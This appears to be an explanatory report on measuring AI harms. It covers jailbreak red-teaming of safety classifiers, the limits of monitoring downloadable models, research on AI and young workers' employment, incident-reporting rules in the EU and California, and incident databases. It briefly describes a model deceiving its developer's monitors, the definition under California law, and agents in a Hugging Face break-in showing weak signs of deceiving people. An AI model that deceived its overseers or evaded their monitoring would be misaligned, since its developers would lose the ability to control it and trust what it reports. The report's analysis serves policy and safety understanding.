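In about 1,700 hours of work, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system. A universal jailbreak here means an attack that gets the system to answer all eight questions in half as much detail as the unprotected model. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Paid red-teamers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside that programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers will keep looking for weaknesses in the monitors, as they will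 in the model itself.

The 0.05 percent comes from a trial in December 2025 in which the system recorded which requests it would have refused, without refusing them. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would produce 5,000 refusals a day. If only 100 of the requests were harmful, at least 98 percent of the refused requests would be harmless. These classifiers cover only weapons capable of mass casualties, and a developer might accept this many mistaken refusals to prevent an attack with such weapons.

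### Models that anyone can download

All this monitoring depends on the developer running the model. When someone runs published or stolen weights on their own computer, the developer never sees the requests or answers and has no account to review or ban. The user can disable a linear probe as easily as any other filter, because the probe is a separate calculation and the model can answer without it.

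Some monitoring is still possible. Many people use downloadable models through hosting companies, which can run classifiers and suspend customers much as a developer can. A criminal can avoid these companies by running the model on private hardware. Banks and chemical suppliers can make their own checks, but they can detect misuse only once it reaches them, and may not learn that AI was involved.

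The lack of monitoring also has benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can examine it without the developer's permission.

### The employment of young workers

To monitor harms that come from wide use, researchers have to study a population. For example, an employer's decision not to hire a graduate does not appear in any chatbot conversation, so they have to compare employment across occupations and ages, then work out how much of any change is due to AI.

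The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of general job losses. The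 gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as a different cause. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they work from home, so firms with many remote staff may prefer experienced people. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Across occupations, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77.

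A correlation that high can make one cause look like the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that both measures are on the same scale with an ordinary correlation of 0.77, that remote work lowers the share of beginners among new hires by 5 percentage points per unit of exposure, and that AI has no effect. A researcher who looks only at exposure to AI will find an apparent effect of 0.77 × 5 ≈ 3.9 points. Including both measures removes this bias but multiplies the standard error by 1 ÷ √(1 − 0.77²), or about 1.6, so a real but modest effect of AI could go undetected.

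Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they examined exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a rise of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors. They say that this doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, and their data end in 2025.

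Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations on the payroll records. The table shows how far young people's employment fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after the researchers adjusted for various differences between occupations. These figures come from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 |
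|---|---|
| None | −17.9% |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8% |
| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |
| All three | −8.0%, not statistically significant |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online career profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also define a junior worker differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the job.

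Adjusting for education halves the estimate, but the reason is unclear. The pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' education, in which case the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. Or AI may replace graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Timing doesn't settle the question either. The economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that hiring of junior staff began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, so he suspects remote work. In the payroll data, exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and some of the later decline reversed that gain. But their relative position had returned to its earlier level by late 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points further. The gap has grown from 15 percent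 in July 2025 to 19 percent. AI is a more natural explanation for a growing gap than the 2020 shift to remote work, although slow effects of remote work could produce the same pattern.

Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them, with no similar decline where people mainly use it as an aid. Remote work alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, but occupations that differ in how people use Claude also differ in many other ways.

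The size of the gap is uncertain too. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percent in the payroll data but 2.2 percent in a national survey, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Unemployment figures give little support to the idea that AI is mainly hurting graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees work in occupations less exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market for young people. This is evidence against a large effect on total employment, but unemployment figures can miss a change in the kind of work people find, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and takes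 a job in a café counts as employed.

The evidence shows fairly clearly that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind at the firms ADP covers, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't might help, but the two groups differ in other ways, and a firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI later.

### What developers must report

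Laws can require companies to tell the authorities about harms that the public would not otherwise hear of. The European Union and California both have such laws, but they cover quite different events.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report any "serious incident". This is an incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The usual deadline for high-risk systems is 15 days, but it is shorter for deaths and disruption of infrastructure.

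California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

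A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes unsupervised, or escaping control. The developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
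|---|---|---|
| A program controlling traffic lights fails and a cyclist dies | Yes, if it is a high-risk system | No, unless a frontier model was out of control |
| A fraudster uses a cloned voice to rob a pensioner | Usually not, because ordinary voice-cloning tools are not high-risk systems | No, because the harm is far too small |
| A bank's lending program leads to higher charges for a poor minority | Yes, if this breaches a duty that protects fundamental rights | No |
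| A model deceives its developer's monitors in ordinary use, but nobody is hurt | No, because there is no listed harm | Yes, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Many employers hire fewer young people because of AI | No | No |

The AI Act covers many accidents and some harm from systems that work as designed, but not near misses or most everyday misuse. SB 53 leaves out ordinary accidents and nearly all misuse short of a catastrophe, but it does cover one kind of warning sign before anyone is hurt, a model's deception of its developer. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met California's definition, because nobody was injured and METR found only weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. Neither law covers the hiring of young workers, which involves no single incident and which no one company could observe.

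### What incident counts measure

Public databases cover a wider range of events. On 3 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

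The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor counts incidents and hazards. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or neither. The OECD doesn't independently check the articles, and it acknowledges that its list probably includes only some of what happens.

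The total also includes many entries that few people would call incidents. The entries for early December include Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, a Greek prime minister's talk to students about fake videos, and a Dutch company's lawsuit over the use of its product data. The monitor labels the first two as hazards and the lawsuit as an incident, although it describes the harm as alleged.

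The larger problem is that the monitor can list only what the press reports. A fake photograph of a famous actor is news in several countries, but a pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice may not tell her family. When a clinician gradually loses skill, there is no single event to report. Accidents and misuse with an identifiable victim are therefore much more likely to appear in the monitor than structural harms.

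Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because a count depends on both the number of harms and the share that journalists cover. Time reported that entries in the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of media reports, rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that part of the rise reflected greater media attention. The AI Incident Database (2026) also attributes its many entries on deepfake scams partly to their prominence in media reports. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of the coverage while others are losing it. A theme can lose share because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

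These databases are still useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of harm, since one well-documented case shows that a harm can happen. They can't show how often it happens per million uses. To estimate that, researchers would need developers' usage figures for each system and reports of harm that don't depend on the news.
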